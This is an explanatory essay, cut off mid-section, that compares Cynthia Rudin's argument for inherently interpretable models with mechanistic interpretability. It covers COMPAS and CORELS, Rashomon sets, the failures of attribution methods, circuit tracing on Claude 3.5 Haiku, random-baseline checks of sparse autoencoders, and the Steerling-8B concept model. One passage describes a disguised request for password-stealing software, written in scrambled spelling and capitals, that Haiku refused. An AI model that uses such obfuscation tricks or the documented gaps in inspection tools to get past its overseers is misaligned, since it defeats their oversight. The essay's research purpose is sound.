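# Cynthia Rudin's case for interpretable models compared with mechanistic interpretability and AI safety

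## What Rudin argues, and what mechanistic interpretability attempts

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how people can understand the models computers learn from data. A model is a formula, fitted to past examples, that turns facts about a case into a prediction, such as whether a borrower will default, what an image shows, or which word comes next. Many modern models are neural networks, which pass their input through layers of simple numerical units. Training automatically adjusts the units' settings, often billions of them, and nobody can work out how the network reaches its predictions just by reading those settings.

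Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who directs the Interpretable Machine Learning Lab at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions in areas such as bail, lending and medicine should be made with models designed so that people can understand them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field with close ties to AI safety research, instead study existing networks and try to work out how they compute their answers. Rudin does not appear to have written about mechanistic interpretability directly, so any comparison has to set her arguments beside what researchers in that field say about their own work.

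### Black boxes and interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Outsiders can at least see which variables a complicated but public model uses and analyse its parts, but they may not even be able to run test cases on a simple model that is kept secret. Rudin objects to keeping either kind and adding a post-hoc explanation, meaning an account of the model's outputs that a separate method produces after training. She argues that such an explanation can never match the original model everywhere.

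Her alternative is the interpretable model. In the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) define this as a model that obeys domain-specific constraints to make it, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. For tabular data, where each column has its own meaning (age, number of past strokes), the usual constraint is sparsity, which means using few variables or few rules, because people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. Sparsity makes little sense for photographs, since a classifier that used only five pixels would be no easier to follow. For images, the survey favours networks that compare parts of an image with learned reference cases.

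In compact notation, the survey's training problem is:

$$\min_{f} \left[ \frac{\ell(f, z_1) + \dots + \ell(f, z_n)}{n} + C\,P(f) \right], \qquad f \in \mathcal{F}, \;\; f \text{ satisfies } K$$

Here *F* is the class of candidate models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, and *f* is one candidate. Each *z<sub>i</sub>* is one of *n* training examples, usually the facts of a case and its known outcome. The loss *ℓ* measures how badly *f* does on that example, so the first term is the average error. The penalty *P* grows as the model becomes harder to follow, and might count its rules. The constraint *K* is a requirement the model must meet, for example that predicted risk never falls as the number of past strokes rises. *C* sets how heavily the penalty counts relative to error. If the first term is the share of wrong predictions and the penalty counts rules, then *C* = 0.01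 means that the procedure adds a rule only if doing so removes at least one percentage point of training error.

Rudin concedes that building an interpretable model takes more work than training a black box. Many versions of the problem are computationally hard, and someone who knows the domain has to choose the penalty and constraints.

### Why she denies a general trade-off

Rudin accepts that there is some trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. The 2021 survey says that accuracy almost always suffers when a model becomes extremely small. But she rejects the broader belief that an interpretable model must be less accurate than the best black box. As an example of that belief, she reproduces a chart from the US defence research agency DARPA in which accuracy falls smoothly as explainability rises. The chart has no units on its axes and is not based on data.

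One of her reasons is that interpreting a model's results helps people improve it. In her early work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she tried on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1% in performance. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and processing it again. She still opened with this case in an April 2026 keynote, according to INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026). She said that engineers could not troubleshoot the black-box recommendations about which manholes to repair, and that accuracy improved once interpretable models replaced the black boxes. This is her account of her own project, but interpretability could plausibly help in the same way wherever data are messy.

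Her other reason applies even when nobody changes the data. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, ran several algorithms on a loan-default dataset that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition in explaining black-box models. Over ten test splits, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) reached 69.7% accuracy, an eight-layer neural network 72.2%, plain logistic regression 73.1% and an interpretable two-layer additive model 73.8%. Accuracy varied by about two points from one split to another, so the differences among the better models mean little. A single decision tree with seven end points also reached about 72%.

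Results like these are common for tabular data, and the 2024 paper limits its main claims to tabular data with uncertain outcomes. The 2021 survey acknowledges that neural networks currently have the advantage for images, sound and text. It claims that interpretability does not reduce accuracy there either, based on separate experiments with specially designed networks, mostly image classifiers.

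### Many good models, and the role of noise

Behind the benchmark results lies a theoretical argument about how many good models a dataset allows. The statistician Leo Breiman named the phenomenon the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give different, equally plausible accounts of one killing. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, a paper Rudin co-wrote, define the Rashomon set as

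$$\hat{R}_{set}(\mathcal{F},\theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \}$$

where *L̂*(*f*) is the error of model *f* on the training data, *f̂* is the model in the class with the lowest such error, and *θ* is a small tolerance. If the best model errs on 30% of cases and *θ* is 0.01, the set contains every model that errs on at most 31%. The class can be narrow or broad: *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) allows it to mix linear functions, polynomials and other forms.

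A large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model, for a geometric reason. If every complex model has a simple model within distance *δ* of it, as shallow decision trees often approximate deeper ones, then every ball of radius *δ* inside the Rashomon set contains at least one simple model. A set with room for many non-overlapping balls therefore contains many simple models, all nearly as accurate as the best model. The conclusion depends on the closeness assumption, which Rudin and her co-authors consider reasonable for tabular problems.

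Semenova and colleagues point to noise, meaning randomness in the outcome itself, as a reason the set is large. Two people with identical records may differ in whether they are arrested again because one of them finds a job. Such noise makes a model's measured error less stable. If a model errs on 10% of cases and chance then flips a fifth of the outcomes, its error rate rises to 26% and the variance of its loss rises from 0.09 to about 0.19. Higher variance makes performance on the training data a poorer guide to performance on new cases. An analyst who checks the model on held-out data notices the gap and moves to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees. In that class, a larger fraction of all models comes close to the best one. Semenova and colleagues call this fraction the Rashomon ratio. They prove, under stated assumptions, that it grows as trees get shallower, and they observe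 the same pattern on 19 datasets.

The argument depends partly on a human decision, because the analyst has to respond to overfitting by simplifying. The ratio is also hard to use as a measure, because it changes with the set of candidate models, a problem the 2021 survey discusses. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect and look for accurate simple models where outcomes are noisy, but it does not guarantee that one exists for any particular dataset.

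### Three rules against 130 questions

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Its formula is secret, and computing it can take answers to more than 130 questions. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, with Rudin among them, compared it with lists of if-then rules from their algorithm, CORELS. One such list predicts a new offence within two years in these cases:

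1. The defendant is male and aged 18 to 20.
2. The defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
3. The defendant has more than three prior offences.

For everyone else, it predicts no new offence. CORELS solves a version of the training problem above in which the penalty is the number of rules. It discards groups of lists once it can prove that none of them could beat the best list found so far, and it ends with a proof that no list built from the same candidate rules scores better on the training objective.

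The comparison used 6,907 records from Broward County, Florida. The CORELS lists, which typically had three or four rules, averaged 66.5% accuracy over ten rounds of testing on held-out records. COMPAS averaged 66.0%, and the standard deviation was nearly two points for each. A shorter list that used only age and prior offences did about as well. Logistic regression, random forests and several other standard methods showed no statistically significant difference either.

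Both figures are modest. About 46% of the people in the data reoffended, so predicting "no" for everyone would be right 54% of the time. Simplicity also did not remove racial disparities, since CORELS and COMPAS both wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. But the short list makes a possible cause easy to see, because it uses age and criminal record, and Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had longer records. Fewer inputs also mean fewer chances for clerical errors. If each of 130 answers has an independent 1% chance of a typing error, roughly 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one.

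COMPAS is an odd test of the case against complexity, however, because Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. Its problem is secrecy, which means outsiders have to approximate the formula to test it for racial bias. The news organisation ProPublica fitted its own approximation to the scores and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, partially reconstructed the score and found that it did not seem to vary linearly with age, although ProPublica had assumed that it did. Once they subtracted a nonlinear age effect, the remaining score did not necessarily depend on race. Their reconstruction is also a hypothesis, which only the formula's owner could confirm or refute.

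### Interpretable without being transparent

In Rudin's later work, a model can be interpretable without being public, though the COMPAS dispute might suggest otherwise. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) considers a lender that has to give each rejected applicant a true reason but does not want competitors to copy its model. The model is a set of rules, and meeting any one of them is enough for rejection. An explanation is faithful if it includes every condition of a rule that the applicant met. It may also include other conditions that are true of that applicant.

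Suppose the rule for rejection is "income below 5K". A 19-year-old could receive the explanation "income below 5K and age 20 or under". This is faithful by the definition, because everyone who fits that description is rejected, but it hides that the rule also covers older people. The method, Faithful Defense, picks the extra conditions so that a short explanation applies to as few people in the training data as possible. Each explanation then gives little help to someone trying to reconstruct the model by querying it.

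Interpretability here means that the people affected can follow a correct reason for each decision, while transparency means that outsiders can see the whole model. A drawback of separating the two is that the 19-year-old may well infer that age counted against them, although no rule mentions age. Zhong and colleagues reply that the lender could have split its rule into one for the young and one for the old without changing any decision. This reply defends the explanation as true, but it does not help an applicant who wants to know what to change.

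### What mechanistic interpretability attempts

The most familiar tools for explaining neural networks are attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input mattered to the output. For images, the result is a saliency map, a picture with the influential regions highlighted. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a Siberian husky for which the map for "husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". The map shows which regions influenced the output, but not how the network used them.

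Mechanistic interpretability tries to supply the missing part. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes its main approach, reverse engineering, as breaking a network into components and then identifying the function of each. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define the field more strictly. They require its explanations to meet four conditions: each must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, not the search tools, prompts and other software around it. An ontic explanation refers to things really present in the network, not convenient fictions. A causal-mechanistic explanation traces the steps from input to output without gaps, so a correlation is not enough. A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that an experiment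 could prove wrong.

The definition sets a demanding standard of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. If a calculator adds digit by digit, an explanation in which it looks up each sum in a table could give the right outputs, but it would have only behavioural faithfulness.

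Finding the steps is difficult because a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. To get around this, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very large learned list. They hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept. For example, the activity at the word "Dallas", a list of thousands of numbers, might become "Texas" plus "city" plus a remainder that no feature accounts for.

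A circuit is a small part of a network, made up of features, that researchers propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from the company Anthropic, names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder that the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes as a more interpretable substitute for parts of the network. The circuit they proposed runs from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". They tested this circuit on the original model by suppressing the Texas features and switching on California features in their place, and the model answered "Sacramento".

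The swap could have failed, so the proposed circuit meets the demand for falsifiability. But the circuit is only a partial explanation, because Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin. They report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Rudin's training problem and the sparse autoencoder both reward sparsity, but in different things. Rudin's penalty applies to the model that makes the decision, and her loss compares that model with real events, such as whether the borrower defaulted. A sparse autoencoder produces a description of a finished network, so its penalty applies to the description, and its loss measures how closely the description matches the network's activity. Rudin's argument from noise does not carry over to autoencoders, because a network's own computations are not noisy outcomes that many different formulas fit equally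 well. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that approximating an already chosen model generally involves a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy.

Neither kind of work can replace the other. In the FICO data, scrambling one variable, an external risk estimate, raised the loss of the boosted decision trees by 18% but that of the two-layer additive model by only 1%, although the two predict about equally well. Studying the interpretable model would therefore give the wrong idea of how the boosted trees reach their decisions. Even a complete account of the boosted trees would not show whether the lender needed them.

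## Does the case against explaining black boxes apply to mechanistic interpretability?

Rudin argued against one kind of post-hoc explanation, a second, simpler model that reproduces most of a black box's predictions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability make claims about what happens inside a network, and they can test those claims by changing its internal activity. Only some steps of Rudin's argument depend on the explanation being a separate model that imitates the black box.

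### Why explanations must be wrong

Rudin points out that an explanation that matched a black box on every possible input would equal the original model, so people could use the explanation and discard the model. If they still need the model, the explanation must differ from it on some inputs. She adds that if the two agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong. A judge who cannot tell which ones are wrong has no good reason to trust the explanation of a particular case, and Rudin concludes that the judge cannot trust the black box either.

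A mimic that matches a model's outputs can still explain the model wrongly, because it can reach the same predictions from different features. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and never uses race. Race correlates with both in her datasets, so a fairly accurate mimic could contain the rule "predict arrest because this person is Black". A defendant who received that explanation would learn something false about the model. Rudin would rather call such accounts "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

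Rudin objects to saliency maps because they do not show what a network does with the regions it uses, as in the example of the husky and the flute. The maps tend to highlight edges, so they can look sensible even for a network that is always wrong. She criticises researchers who publish only the map for the correct label, because readers then cannot see that the maps for the other labels are nearly the same.

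### Tests of attribution methods

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency methods by replacing a trained network's weights, the settings that training adjusts, with random values. This destroys what the network has learned, so a saliency map that reflects its learning should change. Some methods were insensitive to the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, also reports that some methods react to changes in the input that don't affect the model, and that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

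*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) later proved that, for model classes as rich as neural networks, some of the most popular attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. The proof applies to methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores.

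A lending model with a single input, income, shows how this can happen. Suppose the model gives an applicant an approval score of 0.2, and the reference score is 0.5. Completeness forces the method to give income a score of −0.3, whether a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's approval score or lower it, so the applicant learns nothing about what to change. Running the model again with a slightly higher income would show its effect on the approval score. Bilodeau and colleagues find that, once someone has defined the task, repeated runs of the model can outperform many complex attribution methods.

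The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but not how often they do in practice. Still, the evidence largely supports Rudin on attribution. Barez and colleagues recommend these methods for triage, debugging and initial audits, but consider them insufficient on their own for finding out how a model computes its answer.

### Partial accounts and interventions

Defenders of mechanistic interpretability can reply that an incomplete account can still be true of what it covers. A description of the circuit that runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" is still true if it omits the network's direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". Rudin's 90% example concerns a mimic that answers every case and gets some wrong, whereas a claim about a circuit concerns one behaviour on particular prompts and can leave everything else open. However, as Barez and colleagues note, researchers often cannot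 tell whether the computation they found is sufficient for the behaviour or is one of several mechanisms that produce it together, which weakens this reply.

Another reply is that researchers can test their claims by intervening. In Rudin's example, someone who could edit the inputs could expose the false rule about race by changing only race and seeing that the prediction stayed the same. Researchers do something similar with features inside a network. *Circuit Tracing* describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The proposed circuit has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 plus 9.

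By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiments support the claim that the last digit has its own path, but not this simple account of how the path works. Researchers could not learn this from a mimic that they compare with the original only by its outputs.

Circuits also partly answer the complaint about saliency maps, because they propose intermediate steps. Circuit tracing uses attribution to measure how much one feature contributes to another, but the researchers hold fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another, so that direct effects between features are linear for a given prompt. Each contribution is then the first feature's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection.

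The drawback is that the resulting graphs do not explain why information moved. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "(B) 1945" in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)" but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Rudin's complaint about saliency maps applies almost unchanged to this graph.

### How closely circuit tracing matches the model

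The graphs come from a "replacement model", in which learned features replace the network's multilayer perceptrons, the blocks of units that transform information at each word, while the attention parts stay the same. The researchers measured how often the replacement's most likely next word matched the original's. For a small 18-layer language model, their largest replacement matched on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. *Circuit Tracing* gives no such figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the features reproduced Haiku's activity less accurately, with an average error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the small model.

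By Rudin's standard, 50% is very poor. But to explain an individual answer, the researchers first add back the residual, the part of the activity that the features failed to reproduce. The corrected replacement matches the original's output exactly on that prompt. The correction guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the explanation is right. However, the graph shows the residual as separate "error nodes", so a reader can see where the explanation has gaps, a warning that Rudin's judge does not get.

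Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software that had been disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, which mark computation the method could not explain, and the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Unusual inputs like this one are often the ones safety researchers most want to understand.

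Error nodes do not reveal every mistake, since features can reproduce the right activity by the wrong steps. The researchers compared the graphs with interventions on the original model. One feature's influence on another in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. They also made the same changes in the corrected replacement and the original. The effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. They conclude that their circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level.

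Removing nodes to make a graph readable reduces its fidelity further. Completeness here measures how much of the input to a graph's important nodes comes from features and words rather than from error nodes or removed nodes. For one prompt, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (the default setting), and 0.58 with 27 nodes.

Later work reports higher figures, but on different measures and models. The replacement score, a common measure, is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt through features. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 on two small open models. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a replacement score of 0.617 and completeness of 0.902 for a new training method, on 100 prompts. These scores don't measure how often the outputs match.

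*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) does report a match rate of 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The study measured this on its own task prompts, so it does not show that the 50% has nearly doubled. In image models, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) finds that replacing only late layers changes performance little, but replacing every layer for the whole image reduces it.

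Rudin's dilemma applies most directly to the replacement model. If it matched the original on every prompt, people could run it instead, but it still might not be interpretable in her sense. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with about 235 active at each word or word fragment, far more than her limit of about seven items. Her dilemma depends on a perfectly faithful account also being simple enough to follow, which may not be possible for a large network.

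### Many circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit can perfectly reproduce the same network's behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such circuits in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network, and 85 computed XOR perfectly.

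They then interpreted the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, and kept every interpretation that was consistent with the units' activity. The circuits had about 536 valid interpretations each on average, and more than 45,000 in total.

Interventions did not determine which algorithm the network used. In a second search, Méloux and colleagues started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that could implement them. They counted a placement as perfect only if changing a step in the algorithm and changing the corresponding units always had the same effect on the output. They found 159 perfect placements, including some for each algorithm.

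As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number. In a larger network that separated handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Some of this multiplicity may be harmless. A network can contain several working copies of a computation, so finding 85 sufficient circuits does not mean that 84 of them are false. The competing interpretations are a more serious problem because they assign different logic to the same units. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their tiny networks differ drastically from language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

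Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe one such conflict from published research, in which two apparently valid explanations of how the same model performs one algorithmic task give contradictory mechanisms. They propose choosing between rival explanations by qualities such as simplicity and success on new data. Simplicity alone is unlikely to be enough, since it did not single out one explanation in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues.

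Méloux and colleagues also discuss a pragmatic reply, that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control the model, whether or not it is unique. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants to change one behaviour, but it means giving up the claim to have found the steps that the network really uses, which is the claim Rudin's warning about mimics addressed. Rudin welcomes a large Rashomon set because developers can choose a simple model from it, but the simplest of many explanations of a network is not necessarily the true one.

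### Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

All of these circuits depend on their parts being real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested whether sparse autoencoders find real features by using artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 features, mixed about 20 at a time into lists of 100 numbers, and trained four kinds of autoencoder to recover them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. But three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activity well even when most of its features are not the true ones.

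They then trained autoencoders on real language models and compared them with versions whose training was constrained by random values. In the strongest of these baselines, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point. The table gives their main scores.

| Test | Trained autoencoder | Near-random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
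| Predicting a feature's activity from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying concepts such as sentiment | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row matters most for the reply about interventions. In that test, researchers try to make a model answer that Paris is in Japan without changing its other answers about the city. Near-random features did this as well as trained ones, so a successful edit is weak evidence that a feature is one of the network's own units.

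However, "near-random" is somewhat overstated, because training could still turn each direction by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for real learning. When the directions were random and completely fixed, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and editing to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not as a rejection of sparse autoencoders. They did not test the related methods that circuit tracing uses.

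Stricter tests do separate trained features from random ones. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared the features of image models with labels people had given to photographs. They also edited photographs to change one thing, such as a bird's breast from plain to spotted, and checked whether the matching features responded. The response score fell to nearly zero for untrained autoencoders and random activity. Trained autoencoders did clearly better, but they matched the human labels much less closely than simple classifiers trained on those labels did. The network's activity contained more information about these concepts than the individual features captured.

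In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and dataset. Reconstruction scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each feature and then predict from the description where the feature would be active. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity was only 0.02 to 0.43. Part of the shortfall may come from the method, because the language model saw captions of image patches instead of the images. A more troubling result for the field is that most of the standard measures did not agree with one another, so a good score on one is little evidence of a good score on the others.

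### Which parts of the argument carry over

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong applies to anything that stands in for a whole model, including the bare replacement model. It does not refute the narrower claim that a network uses a particular path on particular prompts. Her warning about mimics applies much more strongly. Researchers can intervene on a network, which they could not do with COMPAS, but the XOR networks and near-random features show that a false account can pass some intervention tests too. *Circuit Tracing* treats its graphs mainly as a source of hypotheses, which is close to the modest language Rudin wants for approximations.

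Whether her conclusion about trust applies depends on what the explanation is for. If a researcher wants to know whether a model ever identifies a state before naming its capital, one well-tested circuit can be enough. A defendant who wants the reason for one decision needs an explanation that is accurate for that decision, and circuit tracing gave its developers no satisfying insight for most of the prompts they tried.

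Proving that a model lacks a capability is even harder. Barez and colleagues list this among the purposes for which mechanistic analysis is most needed, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. But a partial circuit has the same limitation, because it can show that one path to a behaviour exists while another may lie in the unexplained part of the network.

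## Networks trained to be understandable, from images to language

Sparse autoencoders address a problem that also concerns Rudin's lab. A single neuron in a network can respond to unrelated things. In their 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues show a neuron that responds strongly to both dining tables and Greek-style buildings. Rudin's lab calls such a neuron impure, and mechanistic interpretability researchers call it polysemantic. Knowing that it is active is not enough to tell what the network has detected. Rudin's lab tries to prevent the problem during training, whereas most mechanistic researchers try to untangle the network afterwards.

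### Giving each concept its own neuron

The 2021 survey writes the goal as a constraint on training:

$$\text{Signal}(c, \text{neuron}) = \text{Signal}(c, \text{layer})$$

All the information about a concept that passes through a layer must go through one particular neuron. The neuron for "lamp", for example, is active only when the network has found evidence of a lamp. Training a separate lamp detector would not achieve this, because detectors for different concepts can all be accurate while their outputs still rise and fall together, as they might for beds and lamps.

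Rudin's lab introduced concept whitening in 2020. People collect example images of each concept, then training makes the chosen neurons' activity uncorrelated and lines up each concept's examples with one neuron. Rudin and colleagues report that the resulting concepts are purer than those in a standard network, with no loss of accuracy.

They also list the method's limits. It works on one layer at a time, and it leaves some neurons in that layer unconstrained to represent information the concepts don't cover. Separating 500 concepts would require example images of all 500. People also have to choose the right concepts, and in a test on skin lesions the available labels may not have included the concept that mattered most to the network's prediction of malignancy.

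A sparse autoencoder doesn't need such a list, and it can learn far more features than the layer has neurons, while whitening can separate at most one concept per neuron. This is an advantage if, as many mechanistic researchers believe, networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. But an autoencoder's features are unlabeled, and the tests against random baselines showed that they may not be the network's own parts. With whitening, people choose the named concepts first and then train the network to fit them.

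### Classifying birds by comparison

Rudin's lab took a different approach in ProtoPNet, a 2019 image network that classifies by comparing parts of a photograph with prototypes, which are learned reference cases. To identify a bird, it works as follows:

1. Ordinary image-processing layers turn the photograph into a grid, in which each cell is a list of numbers describing one patch.
2. The network compares every patch with its prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow.
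3. For each prototype, it records how similar the closest patch is and where in the photograph that patch lies.
4. It adds up the similarity scores, with learned weights, to get a total for each species, and chooses the species with the highest total.

During training, the method moves each prototype onto the nearest encoded patch from a real training photograph of the same species, so the network can display the patch it uses as a reference. On a standard dataset of 200 bird species, the network's accuracy was comparable to that of black-box networks.

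This is more informative than a saliency map, because it shows what the network compared each region with. It can also expose bad reasons for a prediction. For example, a doctor could see if a network for mammograms had learned a prototype from text printed on the images. However, the network compares lists of numbers, and Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that people may not understand how it gets from the image to those numbers. They argue that people can still check by eye whether it has found the right feature. That check can fail, because a person might think two patches match because of their shape when the network has matched them by colour.

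### A simpler model from an opaque one

The lab has also used an opaque network to find a simpler model. Mirai, a neural network from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from a mammogram. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, including Rudin, found that Mirai relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts (*AsymMirai*, *Radiology*, 2024). Their model, AsymMirai, keeps the layers of Mirai that extract image features but replaces the rest with a direct comparison of matching regions in the two breasts, so a radiologist can see which region produced the score.

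They tested both models on about 210,000 mammograms and compared them by area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops cancer than to one who does not. AsymMirai reached 0.79 for one-year risk and 0.66 for five-year risk, while Mirai reached 0.84 and 0.71. The two models' one-year predictions had a correlation of 0.68, which suggests that asymmetry explains much but not all of what Mirai does.

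The simpler model was therefore somewhat less accurate than Mirai, contrary to what Rudin's general position would suggest. It also depends on Mirai's opaque feature extractor. Still, the case shows how the two research programmes can help each other, since a hypothesis about how a black box works led to a model that doctors can check.

### Does the argument from noise reach language?

Rudin's argument that noisy outcomes leave room for accurate simple models does not carry over easily to text. Text is noisy, because most sentences could continue in several ways. But the argument also depends on complex models overfitting, which gives an analyst a reason to choose a simpler class. Language models trained on very large collections of text mostly do not overfit.

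In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary language models of four sizes on the same 10 billion tokens (words or word fragments). Perplexity on held-out text, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, fell from 21.5 for the smallest model, with 124 million parameters (adjustable settings), to 15.2 for the largest, with 1.6 billion. The larger models were better on new text, so these results give an analyst no reason to choose a small one.

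The Rashomon effect could still help in another way, because networks that predict equally well can differ greatly internally. Developers might choose one with readable parts, even if it is large. Two projects from Guide Labs, which builds interpretable language models, pursue this idea, and both cite Rudin's work as a precedent.

### Steerling-8B and its library of concepts

A concept bottleneck is a layer that makes a network compute its prediction from scores for named concepts. *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (Sun, Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes an early application of the idea to text, using classifiers with a few hundred concepts each. On film reviews, the best version reached 94.8% accuracy, compared with 94.2% for an ordinary network and 91.4% for the same method without a step that corrected the concept labels. The correction set a concept's score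 to zero if the concept belonged to a different class from the review, which put information about the right answer into the labels. Some of the concepts may therefore have worked partly as class labels.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a general language model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs released the work in August 2026. Julius Adebayo, who led the 2018 test of saliency methods, supervised the project.

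The team first had to build a list of concepts. A language model tagged 44 million passages, and the team condensed about 500 million tags into 33,732 labels, mostly topics but also tones and other attributes. A smaller model then applied these labels to about 11 billion passages of training text.

To check that the concepts meant something to people, the team showed volunteers only the words most typical of each concept. The volunteers recognised a clear concept in 55% of cases and found the words incoherent in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, raters gave the library's names 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names written by people. These results are good evidence that the names suit the word lists, but they don't show whether the network uses a concept in the way its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries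 hidden information about gender.

The concept layer sits between the main network and the output. It splits the score of each candidate token *y* into three parts:

$$\text{score}(y) = W_y \cdot \hat{k} \;+\; W_y \cdot \hat{u} \;+\; W_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

Here *k̂* is the combined contribution of the named concepts, and *û* is the combined contribution of about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own. The residual *ε* is the part of the network's internal state that the concepts do not reproduce. *W<sub>y</sub>* is a list of weights that turns each of these three parts into a score for token *y*. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at each token.

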